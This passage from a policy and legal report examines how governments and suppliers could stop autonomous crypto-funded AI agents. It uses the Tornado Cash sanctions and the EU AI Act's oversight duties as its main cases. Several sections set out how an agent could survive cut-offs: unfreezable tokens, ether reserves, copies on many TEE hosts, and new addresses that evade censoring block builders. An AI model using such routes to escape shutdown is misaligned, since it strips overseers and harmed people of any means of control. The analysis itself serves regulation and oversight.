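In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 makes this ability a legal requirement. A company that issues payment stablecoins under the Act must be technically able to seize, freeze, burn or block its tokens, and must do so when a court or federal agency lawfully orders it to. The order must identify the tokens or accounts with reasonable precision, and the people affected must be able to seek a review. American trading platforms may offer a foreign company's stablecoin only if that company can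 and will comply with such orders. The Act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

An agent therefore gains little by switching from one regulated dollar token to another. It could hold ether or bitcoin, which no company can freeze, but their prices vary widely while its bills stay roughly the same in dollars. A few stablecoins, such as Liquity's LUSD, have no issuer that can freeze them, though fewer suppliers accept them. The agent would have to switch before a freeze, because it cannot exchange frozen tokens.

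After a freeze, the program keeps running until the agent can no longer pay for computing. Suppose the agent that spends $40 a day has $50,000 in USDT and has paid $280 in advance for computing. If Tether freezes the USDT and the agent has no other money or income, it runs for another week. If it also holds $5,000 in ether, it lasts about four months longer.

The developer may also be able to cut off an agent's money. If the agent's copies use the kind of shared wallet that Qu and colleagues expect in early systems, the developer can empty it, and the copies can no longer pay for anything.

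### Exchanges, social platforms and web addresses

A company that runs a cryptocurrency exchange can refuse an agent's business or lock its account and the funds in it. Few agents should need such an account, because they can swap tokens through smart contracts without providing identification. Smart contracts are a weaker substitute for an agent that needs dollars in a bank, or one that funds itself by selling its own token, since the token may lose much of its value if large exchanges stop listing it.

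An agent that loses its social media account can no longer post there, but it keeps its money. *Sovereign Agents* says that no platform has the power to remove an agent on decentralized infrastructure, but it also describes how Twitter could have suspended Truth Terminal. An agent can open an account elsewhere, but its followers may not come with it. Losing followers hardly matters for a trading agent, but an agent that relies on donations or on interest in its token could lose its income too, and run out of money months later.

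A domain registrar, a company that sells web addresses, can suspend an agent's address. The agent's program keeps running, but customers' software can no longer find it, so an agent that sells weather forecasts would stop earning. It could buy an address from another registrar, but would have to tell its customers the new one. An agent that only buys things does not need a web address.

### Three configurations

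The table applies this analysis to three imaginary agents. The first runs in a commercial cloud, rents its model, and has an owner who keeps a copy of the wallet key. The second also rents its model but runs in a single provider's TEE, and no human can update it or see its key. The third uses an open-weight model and runs as several copies on TEE machines that belong to different people. The copies share a wallet, get their keys from a common service and can rent new machines on their own.

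| Who cuts it off | Cloud agent with a wallet | Agent in one provider's TEE | Open-weight agent on many TEE hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Paused until the owner finds another model | Ended in practice, unless its code includes a fallback | No effect |
| Machine host | Stopped, but the owner can restart it elsewhere | Ended; its money is stranded unless a key service can restore the key | Loses one copy |
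| Key management service | Not used | No effect until a restart, then money stranded | Running copies continue; new ones cannot get the keys |
| DePIN marketplace | Not used | Not used | Cannot rent there; needs another marketplace |
| Blockchain access provider | Payments pause until the owner changes provider | Payments pause, permanently if the code allows only one provider | Payments pause until it changes provider |
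| Stablecoin issuer | Frozen tokens stranded | Frozen tokens stranded | Frozen tokens stranded for every copy |
| Exchange | Deposits stranded; the owner can use another exchange | Little effect if it trades through smart contracts | Little effect if it trades through smart contracts |
| Social platform | Silenced there | Silenced there | Silenced there |
| Domain registrar | Customers cannot find it until the owner gets a new address | Customers cannot find it, permanently if it cannot register a new address | Customers cannot find it until it gets a new address |

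The maker of an agent sealed in a single TEE can no longer switch it off, but a host can do the agent more lasting harm than it could do to an ordinary cloud agent. When a cloud company closes an ordinary agent's account, the owner can restart the program elsewhere with the same wallet. Nobody can do this for the sealed agent, because the design that prevents its maker from stopping it also prevents the maker from restarting it with the same wallet.

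Only the agent on many hosts comes close to Hu and Rong's description. No model company or host can end it alone. The stablecoin issuer and whoever controls the key service still have power over it, because adding machines does not change who issues its dollars or approves its code. Even they might not be able to end it quickly, since an agent with some ether, steady customers and several running copies might survive a freeze. Hu and Rong's claim is therefore plausible for this design if it means that no single decision would end the agent at once.

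Real examples are harder to find. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built a fully self-sovereign agent. Hu and Rong's main example is Spore.fun, which they say has produced five generations of offspring that the original deployers cannot terminate. But reproducing for five generations doesn't show that the agents could survive a determined attempt to stop them. The server also had a built-in rule for ending agents whose tokens did badly, so a mechanism for stopping them existed.

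Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments affects how common such agents are, but not whether they can exist. This is probably right, since one skilled, anonymous developer could be enough to create one. They add that rare systems can still do great damage, citing botnets (networks of hijacked computers). But the number of agents matters to a regulator with limited staff. If pressure on a few large suppliers stopped most harmful agents, investigators could focus on the rest.

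### Why builders leave out a stop function

Builders decide whether an agent has an off switch, and Hu and colleagues asked some of them about it in *Trustless Autonomy*. The team held 60- to 90-minute interviews with 13 people who had experience deploying decentralized agents. Most were developers or founders, and the others included researchers and a manager at a decentralized-finance company. The team also analysed ten public recordings, eight from a 2025 summit on agents and Ethereum. One researcher sorted the transcripts by theme, and colleagues reviewed the results.

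The main motive they found was distrust of human operators. Cryptocurrency investors have often lost money when a project's founders suddenly sold their tokens or emptied its fund. An interviewee from an organisation that works on blockchain risk said that people trust an agent with its own keys because no human can dump its holdings. Another asked how depositors could know that an agent had no back door, and thought that only a TEE and proof of each decision could assure them. Some interviewees also objected to the concentration of power in centralized systems.

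One developer went further and said, "AIs are not going to trick people like humans do". The study's background section contradicts this by citing research on deception by language models. The narrower worry about theft is more convincing, but builders can address it without removing every form of control. A switch that stops the program without moving any money would not let an operator steal the deposits. An operator could still abuse it, for instance by selling the agent's token just before switching the agent off.

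Hu and colleagues conclude that a kill switch defeats the purpose of a trustless system because it keeps a human in control. Several people they interviewed were less strict. The Spore.fun developer had installed an automatic kill switch. Another developer, from a decentralized cloud company, wanted human "counselors" to veto unusual or risky actions. The creator of the blockchain social app favoured a group with the power to freeze an agent. Agents on the app had posted material that broke the community's norms, and nobody could delete it. In one of the recordings, Vitalik Buterin described AI as the engine and humans as the steering wheel.

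Technical difficulty is another reason for leaving a switch out. The developer who wanted counselors said that it is very hard to have a kill switch in a TEE unless somebody builds it in on purpose. Legal worries could also lead builders to give up control, whether or not a court would hold them responsible. The interviewee from the risk organisation said that the team had not launched a certain agent's coin, but that it controlled whether the agent kept running and so remained legally responsible for it.

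Qu and colleagues also suggest a commercial motive. Platforms can suspend an agent's account, limit its use of a service or change their rules, so a more independent agent is a safer investment for its developer. This explains why a developer would want several suppliers, but not why they would give up their own off switch, which protects them if the agent starts losing money.

The interviews cannot establish how common any of these views are. The sample is small, and Hu and colleagues found much of it by asking participants to suggest others, which tends to bring in people with similar opinions. The participants were mainly builders and industry pioneers, so the study provides little evidence about customers or people an agent had harmed, who might feel differently about an off switch. The researchers also did not try to shut an agent down. Their table comparing the two kinds of agent lists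 decentralized ones as having no kill switch "by default", but their interviewees described several ways to stop the agents that existed at the time.

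## What happened when governments acted against code that nobody controlled?

In August 2022, the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hide where cryptocurrency came from. Its creators could not switch the contracts off. The case is the closest precedent for a government order against an AI agent that nobody can stop, although Tornado Cash contains no AI.

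### How the mixer worked

Payments on Ethereum are public, so anyone who knows a person's address can see what that person receives and spends. In a mixer, many people deposit equal amounts into a common pool and later withdraw them to new addresses, which hides who paid whom. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe the process. For one ether, it works roughly like this:

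1. The user's software picks a long random secret and computes a hash of it. It sends the hash to the pool's contract together with exactly one ether, and the contract adds the hash to its list of deposits.
2. Later, the software produces a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the listed deposits without showing which one.
3. The contract checks the proof, and checks that nobody has already withdrawn that deposit. It then sends one ether to an address of the user's choice.

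A new address usually has no ether to pay the transaction fee, so a relayer can submit the withdrawal for the user and keep a small part of it, such as 0.02 ether. The relayer sees the proof but not the original deposit.

The pools on Ethereum took deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether, so that nobody could match a deposit to a withdrawal by its size. Privacy increases with the number of depositors, and a lone depositor has none. Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, that if 1,000 people each deposit one ether in a pool, an observer has a one in a thousand chance of guessing who made a particular withdrawal.

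The early contracts had an operator who could change them, but in May 2020 the developers permanently gave up this power. After that, according to Brownworth and colleagues, only a change to Ethereum itself could alter the pools.

The developers kept some influence over the rest of the service. They ran a website that let people use the pools without writing code, and in 2021 a DAO began making decisions about the service by voting with a token called TORN. The DAO did not control the pools, so an attacker who captured a majority of its votes in May 2023 could take TORN from the DAO's own contract but could not withdraw other people's ether from the pools.

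### The sanctions and the companies that complied

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list on 8 August 2022. It said people had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019. Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper* reports that this total included at least $455 million stolen on behalf of North Korea. The listing included the addresses of Tornado Cash's contracts and barred Americans from dealing with the service.

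OFAC normally sanctions countries, companies and people. Before Tornado Cash, it had never sanctioned a smart contract that holds money without a custodian, according to Brownworth and colleagues. In November 2022, OFAC revised the listing to describe Tornado Cash as an organisation made up of its founders, other developers and the DAO.

None of these people could close the pools, but many companies could make them harder to reach. The main websites went offline, and some exchanges blocked transactions involving the listed addresses. GitHub, which stores software projects, suspended the developers' accounts and removed the source code, which it later restored. Circle froze the USDC in the listed contracts. Tether did not freeze its own tokens there at first, and said US authorities had not asked it to.

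Cristodaro and colleagues add that major wallets disabled the Tornado Cash interface or displayed warnings, and that some blockchain access providers refused to pass on requests. A skilled user could get around all of this by running a copy of the published interface and connecting directly to Ethereum. But most people had used the website and now had to do more work for a service that might get them into legal trouble.

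### How far use fell

Brownworth and colleagues counted every deposit and withdrawal in the ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared weekly averages before and after the sanctions.

| Weekly average on Ethereum | Before sanctions | After sanctions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | 74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | 69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | 76% |
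| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | 63% |

The TORN token lost about 60% of its market value within a few days. It had peaked the day before the announcement, which suggests that investors did not expect the sanctions.

Cristodaro and colleagues extended the count to 19 June 2025 and added two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. They report that activity on all three fell by more than 90% within a month, even though the two added chains have weaker links to American companies. To explain the fall on those two chains, they suggest that wallets use the same compliance software on every chain and that users often move money through Ethereum first.

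Their 90% figure probably overstates the lasting change on Ethereum. They say deposits there averaged more than 3,800 a week before the sanctions, which would add up to more than 500,000 since the start of 2020, but their own table lists only about 202,000 through June 2025. The 3,800 may describe a busy period. The Federal Reserve study's average of 1,184 a week fits the total, so its estimate of a fall of about 72% in all transactions is better.

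The two studies also disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that people withdrew large sums at first, but deposits later built up again. On average, the three smaller pools held more ether after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool held less. Their pre-sanctions average starts in early 2020, when the pools were nearly empty, which makes a recovery easier to find.

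The four Ethereum pools together still held about 148,000 ether in June 2025, according to the table by Cristodaro and colleagues. Each deposit has a fixed size, so subtracting withdrawals from deposits gives the balance of each pool. The table therefore does not support their own account either, which is that the pools lost more than two-thirds of over 200,000 ether within 18 months and kept falling. The service had far fewer users after the sanctions, but it still held a lot of money and could give a patient user considerable privacy.

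Neither study had a similar unsanctioned mixer for comparison, and cryptocurrency markets were weak for much of 2022. But use dropped on three separate chains in the same week, so the sanctions are by far the most likely cause.

It is less clear whom the sanctions drove away. Cristodaro and colleagues conclude that a government signal alone can suppress illicit finance, but they did not separate criminals' money from other people's. Someone who has already broken the law has less to fear from a sanctions list than an ordinary user who wants privacy, so the users who left may have been mostly law-abiding. Some may also have moved to other services, which the data do not cover.

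### What block builders did

A Tornado Cash transaction still has to enter a block. Since 2022, most Ethereum validators have left the work of filling blocks to specialists called builders, in a process with three steps:

1. Builders collect waiting transactions and arrange them into blocks that earn as much as possible.
2. They send the blocks to relays, which check them and pass on each builder's identity and bid.
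3. The validator whose turn it is, called the proposer, picks a bid without seeing the transactions, and the relay publishes the block.

A builder can leave out any transaction. A proposer can do the same indirectly by accepting blocks only from relays or builders that screen for sanctioned addresses. Tornado Cash was easy to screen for because its contracts have fixed, published addresses.

Brownworth and colleagues matched blocks to their builders and proposers and checked which blocks contained a Tornado Cash transaction. Ethereum produces about 50,000 blocks a week, while Tornado Cash had about 650 transactions a week after the sanctions, so most blocks would contain none even if nobody refused them. The useful measure is therefore which builders never included a Tornado Cash transaction.

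At first, the large builders mostly ignored the sanctions, and the share of blocks with a Tornado Cash transaction rose slowly. Meanwhile, six Ethereum users sued the Treasury, but on 17 August 2023 a federal district court in Texas ruled that the sanctions were lawful. By the end of that month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun to leave out Tornado Cash transactions. The 89% is probably a share of the blocks made by the 12 large builders in the study, which together made about 79% of all blocks over the whole period.

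Titan Builder, a company that made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks between February and December 2023, handled almost all the Tornado Cash transactions that these builders still processed. On the study's fitted trend, the share of all blocks with a Tornado Cash transaction dropped only from about 1.4% to 1.2% after the ruling. Excluding Titan and another builder, Faith, the share dropped from about 1.1% to 0.4%.

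Such a small overall change is expected if even a few builders keep accepting the transactions. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds. If only 10.6% of blocks accept a transaction, and they arrive at random, the average wait is 12 ÷ 0.106, or just under two minutes. If willing builders make only 1% of blocks, the average wait is 20 minutes. A transaction is blocked entirely only if every builder refuses it and no proposer fills a block independently.

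Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the court ruling changed the builders' minds by making the law clearer. But on 23 August, six days after the ruling, US prosecutors announced charges against two of Tornado Cash's founders, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov. Builders who stopped at the end of August could have been reacting to either event. The study's data end in December 2023, before a higher court overturned the ruling, so they cannot settle the matter by showing whether builders then returned.

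Brownworth and colleagues also tried to explain why some builders continued to include Tornado Cash transactions. Blocks with these transactions paid up to 23% less in priority fees, the extra money users offer for quick service, and the researchers infer that the builders' motive was philosophical. The lower fees show that users were not bribing builders, but a builder loses nothing by adding a paying transaction to a block with spare room. Titan may also not have thought that the law required it to filter, a possibility the researchers raise.

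These results count against Hu and Rong's claim that validators are penalized for refusing a transaction. Some of the largest proposers proposed no blocks containing a Tornado Cash transaction during the study. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, also notes that users, builders and proposers can all affect how well a blockchain resists censorship.

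Hu and Rong are right, though, that the network as a whole kept processing Tornado Cash transactions. The two largest proposers, which made 40% of blocks, continued to accept them. To keep them out completely, most validators would have had to reject other validators' blocks that contained them. Brownworth and colleagues report no attempt to do this. They found that users reacted most strongly, builders less so and proposers least.

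### Van Loon v. Treasury

The six users appealed, and on 26 November 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit overturned the district court's decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The main law behind the sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The case therefore depended on whether an immutable smart contract is property.

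The judges started from the ordinary meaning of property, which is something a person can own. An owner can normally keep others out. Nobody, including the people who wrote the code, could keep anyone out of the Tornado Cash pools. The judges observed that even the North Korean hackers the Treasury wanted to stop could still withdraw their money.

The Treasury pointed to its own regulations, which count contracts and services as property. The court replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and that an immutable program has nobody on the other side to make or keep a promise. It also saw the pools as a tool that people could use to perform a service, rather than as a service themselves.

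The judges acknowledged that criminals' use of such software is a real problem but said Congress would have to update a law written before the modern internet. The users had challenged only the listing of the immutable contracts, so the ruling does not protect a contract that somebody can still change.

The ruling may cover only part of a DeAgent. An immutable treasury contract resembles the Tornado Cash pools, but an agent's server belongs to its host. The holder of a private key can also exclude everyone else from the money at its address, so that money looks much more like property. If no human has the key, a government might struggle to say who owns the money. The Fifth Circuit did not have to answer that question. Its rulings bind federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

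The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025. In April, the district court declared the original listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. Cristodaro and colleagues' results show no rebound in transactions or new users on any of the three chains in the following three months, although their abstract mentions a partial recovery.

The sanctions discouraged people from using the mixer even after they ended. Three months may have been too short a time for people to return to a service with a criminal reputation. A mixer also has trouble regaining users because each one gets less privacy when there are few others.

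### The trials of Pertsev and Storm

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024, a court in 's-Hertogenbosch convicted him of laundering about $2.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. Crypto Valley Journal's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm fights for acquittal in court* reports that the court also confiscated his Porsche and cryptocurrency worth €1.9 million.

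Pertsev could not have stopped any particular deposit, but the Dutch judges did not accept this as a defence. They reasoned that the service worked as its makers had designed it, and that Pertsev could have included a way to act against abuse. He appealed, and in February 2025 a court let him leave prison under electronic monitoring while he prepared his case.

American prosecutors charged Storm with conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, to launder money and to evade sanctions. In August 2025, a jury in New York convicted him on the first charge, which carries up to five years in prison, but could not agree on the other two.

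Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, and she heard both sides on 9 April 2026. When she asked whether creating Tornado Cash was a crime, a prosecutor said no but suggested that maintaining it could be. Prosecutors argued that Storm had deployed and updated the service and collected millions in fees while knowing that sanctioned hackers were using it.

Storm's defence relied on the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music*, a copyright case about an internet provider. It argued that knowing that others misuse a product does not prove criminal intent. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, it also said that maintaining a lawful service does not make someone an accomplice of the criminals who use it. Failla did not rule at the hearing. Prosecutors asked to retry Storm on the two undecided charges between 5 and 12 October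 2026.

The prosecution's case is mostly about what Storm kept doing for the service, such as updating it and collecting fees. A developer who keeps paying for an agent's server or repairing its code has a similar role. The argument applies less easily to a developer who launches an agent and does no further work on it.

The two countries also give developers different incentives. After the August verdict, US Justice Department official Matthew Galeotti said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime, and that the department would no longer bring new cases over truly decentralized software that only automates transactions between users. Crypto Valley Journal notes that this policy conflicts with the continuing case against Storm. If prosecutors follow the policy, American developers have a legal reason to give up control of their software, whereas the Dutch judges treated giving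 up control as part of what made Pertsev guilty.

### The incapacitation gap

Hu and Rong's main example of the incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, which its founders could not stop. They argue that giving orders to people works only if somebody is responsible for the system, officials can detect violations, a government has authority over the responsible person, and that person can change what the system does.

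Tornado Cash met the first three conditions reasonably well. Its founders were known, its transactions were public, and at least two countries could put a founder on trial. It failed the fourth because Pertsev could take part in running the website but could not close a pool, whether he was in jail or free.

The accountability gap can occur without this problem. If an unknown person launches an agent on an ordinary rented server, police may never find that person, but the hosting company can switch the agent off the same day.

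Hu and Rong write that punishment had "no causal purchase on the running code". This is literally true, because the pools ran the same instructions after Pertsev's conviction as before. Hu and Rong also cite both studies of the sanctions and accept that transactions fell because companies complied.

They go too far when they add that the threat of prison had no effect on the service's operation and that deterrence failed, because a mixer depends on people, who can be deterred. Pertsev's arrest came in the same week as the sanctions, so weekly data cannot show how much each contributed to the fall in use. The change among block builders also came within days of the charges against Storm. This timing doesn't prove that the prosecutions mattered, but it makes it hard to claim that they had no effect.

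Hu and Rong also say that either gap alone is enough to defeat this kind of regulation. Whether that is true depends on the regulator's goal. The sanctions on Tornado Cash failed completely to stop it from working, but they largely succeeded in reducing how many people used it, even though they later turned out to be unlawful.

### How an agent differs from a mixer

An agent should be easier to shut down than Tornado Cash in one way, because it depends on a host and a model company. Sanctions could halt the agent by scaring either company into dropping it. Tornado Cash needs neither a server nor a language model, and its users pay the transaction fees, so the mixer has no bills of its own. Its code is on Ethereum, and the pools would still be there if nobody used them for ten years. Sanctions therefore only made Tornado Cash less convenient to use.

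Marino and Juels argue that governments can still have some control at exchanges and other places where people turn cryptocurrency into money or goods. Tornado Cash itself never had to use such places, although its users did. An agent uses them regularly because it has to buy computing power. Marino and Juels warn that it could choose an exchange that barely checks its customers, or pass its money through a mixer first.

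In other respects, an agent could be harder to deal with. Tornado Cash suffered because it depended on many users, who could be scared away. An agent that trades with its own money needs no customers and has no reputation to lose. Builders would also find it harder to refuse an agent's transactions, because an agent can create a new address in less than a second, while Tornado Cash's contracts cannot move. Builders could trace the agent's money to each new address through public records, but they would have to update their lists of refused addresses constantly.

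A mixer is also much easier to predict than an agent with a language model. A Tornado Cash pool only accepts deposits and pays out withdrawals, so anyone who read its code in 2020 could tell what it would always do. The Treasury could decide whether the service was dangerous by looking at who used it. An agent might offer weather forecasts one week and send fraudulent messages the next, without any change to its code. A regulator who waited for evidence of harm, as the Treasury did with Tornado Cash, could find that the agent was already doing something else.

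## Whose law applies to an agent that runs across borders?

The Netherlands and the United States each put a founder of Tornado Cash on trial, although the service ran on computers all over the world. These trials are evidence against the claim, repeated by Hu and Rong, that no single country's law fully applies to an agent.

In a hypothetical case, a developer in Singapore launches an agent that offers to exchange the stablecoin USDC for ether. One copy runs on a rented server in Germany and another in Texas, and both settle their trades on Ethereum. The agent advertises on a French-language website. A buyer in Lyon sends it 5,000 USDC and receives nothing.

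### Three kinds of power

In law, "jurisdiction" can mean a state's power to make rules, its courts' power to judge disputes, or its officials' power to enforce the result, for instance by seizing a server. International law gives states a lot of freedom to make rules but very little to enforce them abroad.

The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in 1927. A French steamer, the *Lotus*, had hit a Turkish ship on the high seas and killed eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch when he reached Istanbul. The court allowed the prosecution because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship, although France could have tried him too. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. French police therefore cannot enter a data centre in Texas without US permission, even if French law plainly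 forbids what an agent running there did.

### Who can claim the case

States usually justify applying their law on one of a few grounds. The table applies them to the fraud in Lyon.

| Ground | What it requires | Who could rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Part of the conduct took place in the state | Singapore, where the developer launched the agent; Germany and the United States, where it ran |
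| Effects | The harm occurred in the state | France |
| Nationality | The accused is a citizen or, in some countries, the victim is | The developer's home country; France, if the buyer is French |
| Place of business | The seller has its registered office or management in the state | Singapore, if the developer runs a company there |
| Targeting | The seller aimed its business at customers in the state | France |

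France has the strongest claim. Under its criminal code, an online offence against a person living in France counts as committed on French soil. The buyer could also sue at home, because EU rules let consumers use their own courts against a trader who directs business at their country, even one based outside the EU. Judges decide whether a trader does this by looking at signs such as the website's language, currency and advertising.

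Singapore can act even when nobody there has lost money. Since June 2025, anyone providing digital token services from Singapore has needed a licence, even if all their customers are abroad. The Monetary Authority of Singapore has said it will generally not grant one.

The German and American claims rest mainly on the servers. American courts are reluctant to rely on such weak connections. They have held that US wire fraud law does not cover a foreign scheme that used American networks only incidentally. They can judge a foreign developer only if that person had enough deliberate contact with the place where the court sits, and one rented server in Texas might not be enough.

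No state has a good claim to jurisdiction over an agent just because it runs on Ethereum, whose validators are in many countries. In a 2022 complaint against Ian Balina, a cryptocurrency promoter, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) argued that some purchases took place in the United States because more of Ethereum's computers were there than in any other country. On that reasoning, American law could apply to almost every Ethereum payment in the world.

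Courts have found more sensible ways to locate an online trade. In *Williams v. Binance* (2024), investors sued the exchange over tokens they had bought on it. Binance claimed to have no physical headquarters, but the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit said that the matching of buyers with sellers could not happen "nowhere". It found that the investors had plausibly alleged that their trades took place in the United States, partly because Binance used Amazon's servers there and the investors had placed their orders and paid from there. The ruling only allowed the lawsuit to continue. Applied to an agent, which also runs on real machines and deals with customers who live somewhere, the same reasoning would connect the Lyon trade to France and to the location of whichever server handled it.

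### Orders that cross borders

The buyer therefore has several legal systems to choose from. The hard part is getting one of them to produce a result.

Getting evidence across borders has become easier within the EU. Since 18 August 2026, a French judge has been able to send an order for electronic evidence directly to a hosting company in Germany, which normally has ten days to reply. The host could supply billing records and the IP addresses the customer logged in from, but not the agent's memory if the agent ran in a trusted execution environment (TEE). A German court could still order the host to turn the machine off.

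The Texas host might face conflicting demands. If it also sells to European customers, the same EU rules cover it. But American law generally bars companies that store customers' communications from handing the contents directly to a foreign government, unless the two governments have a special agreement. French investigators might have to ask the US government for help instead, which often takes months.

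Winning in court does not guarantee payment. Other EU countries would enforce a French judgment almost automatically. A Singapore court would normally enforce it only if the developer had been in France when the case began or had accepted the French court's authority. Selling to someone in France over the internet meets neither condition. The buyer could start a new case in Singapore, but the lawyers' fees might exceed the 5,000 USDC.

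### Serving papers on a wallet

A court also has to notify the defendant, which is difficult if nobody knows who the defendant is. In January 2022, thieves took about $8 million from LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange in Liechtenstein. LCX sued the unknown thieves in New York, and that June a judge let its lawyers serve the court papers by sending a token to a wallet that held some of the money. The token contained a link to the papers, and the lawyers could see whether anyone clicked it. The court also ordered a freeze on about $1.3 million in USDC. Another American court let a regulator serve Ooki DAO, a token-governed trading service, through the help chat on its website.

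Hu and Rong mention such experiments with tokens but add that nobody has worked out how to identify anonymous people for enforcement. This is an obstacle to prison sentences and fines, but LCX obtained a freeze without knowing any names, because the judge could give orders to the people who controlled the stablecoin.

Lawyers could serve papers on an agent's wallet in the same way. The agent's software would probably not respond to the token, and an agent is not a legal person that can defend a lawsuit. But a developer who still watched the wallet would learn of the case, and anyone else with a claim to the money could come forward.

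Some governments may eventually give agents official identities that lead back to a responsible person, but these would be of limited help in a case like this one. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a national identity system for agents in China, compares such an identity to a Chinese national ID card, which is not valid as a travel document in Europe. No countries have yet agreed to recognise each other's agent identities. According to the paper, a country with a strong rule of law must refuse tracing requests from a country without one unless they come with equivalent legal protections. If governments follow that principle, investigators will be able to trace agents within some groups of countries but not from one group to another.

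### Who has duties under the AI Act

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act covers providers who put an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if somebody uses the system's output inside it. For example, if a buyer in Lyon relies on an agent's messages, the agent's developer cannot escape the Act because one of its servers is in Texas.

The drafting leaves some doubt about whether the Act covers developers who reach Europe by accident. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) points out that Article 2 refers to output "used" in the EU, while a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, refers to output "intended to be used" there. A developer who never considered European customers might rely on the recital, but that argument is hopeless here because the website is in French.

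In the Act, a "deployer" is someone who uses an AI system under their authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. The person who launches an agent is usually its "provider", meaning someone who develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark, even free of charge. The developer in Singapore is probably both for as long as they run the agent.

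If the agent uses another company's model, that company has duties too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) distinguishes the general-purpose model from the agent built on it, because different obligations apply to each. The German host is neither provider nor deployer, because it rents out a machine and does not use the agent.

Someone who adapts an existing agent can also become a provider. This happens when an organisation puts its own brand on another provider's high-risk system (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026), or when someone changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of the Act, the original provider must then share technical documentation and known ways the system fails, unless it had clearly ruled out such adaptations. This matters for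 DeAgents because builders often copy and modify open-source harnesses.

Releasing the agent under a free licence would not help the developer much. Article 2 of the Act exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to transparency duties. An agent that chats with customers has such a duty, because its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. A fraudulent agent might be illegal outright, because the Act bans certain AI systems that use deception to push people into significantly harmful decisions.

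### When an agent is high-risk

Most of the Act's demanding rules apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for sensitive uses in one of eight areas, which include employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Exchanging tokens is not one of those uses, so the agent in the example would probably not be high-risk, even though it robbed someone. It would be high-risk if it lent money and assessed whether people in France could repay the loans, because credit assessment is one of those uses.

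An agent with a vague purpose is harder to classify. If the developer had told it only to earn money by any legal means, it might exchange tokens one week and screen job applicants the next. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would decide many of these cases against the provider. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe the draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless the provider limits its purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the other documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Under this reading, a developer who releases an agent to pursue any profitable task could have more duties than one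 who builds an agent for a single task.

Data Protection Report quotes the Commission's position that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Human involvement is a duty that follows from that classification.

### The duty to keep a human in charge

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar control that halts it in a safe state.

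A high-risk agent that nobody can stop would plainly break this rule. Its maker could not use being unable to stop it as a defense, because building the agent that way would itself be the violation. A limited pause function might satisfy part of the duty, but somebody must also be able to monitor the agent. A builder who hides the agent's prompts and memory in a TEE would have to give overseers another way to see enough of them to monitor the agent.

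Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 works well even for ordinary agents. An automatic kill switch needs triggers, and nobody can list in advance every situation in which an agent should stop. An overseer can restore an earlier version of a program but cannot always undo what it did. For example, stopping the agent after it has made a payment on Ethereum would not return the buyer's 5,000 USDC. They also find a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. A provider must build in oversight measures or tell deployers which ones to use. Deployers must assign competent overseers, monitor the system and suspend it if serious risks appear, but the Act does not clearly require them to set up complicated measures.

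None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules for the eight sensitive areas now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

The delay could matter more for agents that nobody can change than for ordinary software. Under the Act's transitional rules, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells ordinary software will eventually redesign it and lose the exemption, but a builder who launched a lending agent in 2027 and gave up the power to update it might keep the exemption indefinitely.

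### When the provider is missing or powerless

A developer who gives up control of an agent is still its provider, because the definition depends on having developed the agent and put it on the market. Destroying the last administrator key therefore does not remove the developer's liability as a provider for the launch. But a deployer is someone who uses the agent under their own authority, so once the developer has given up every form of control, the agent may have no deployer.

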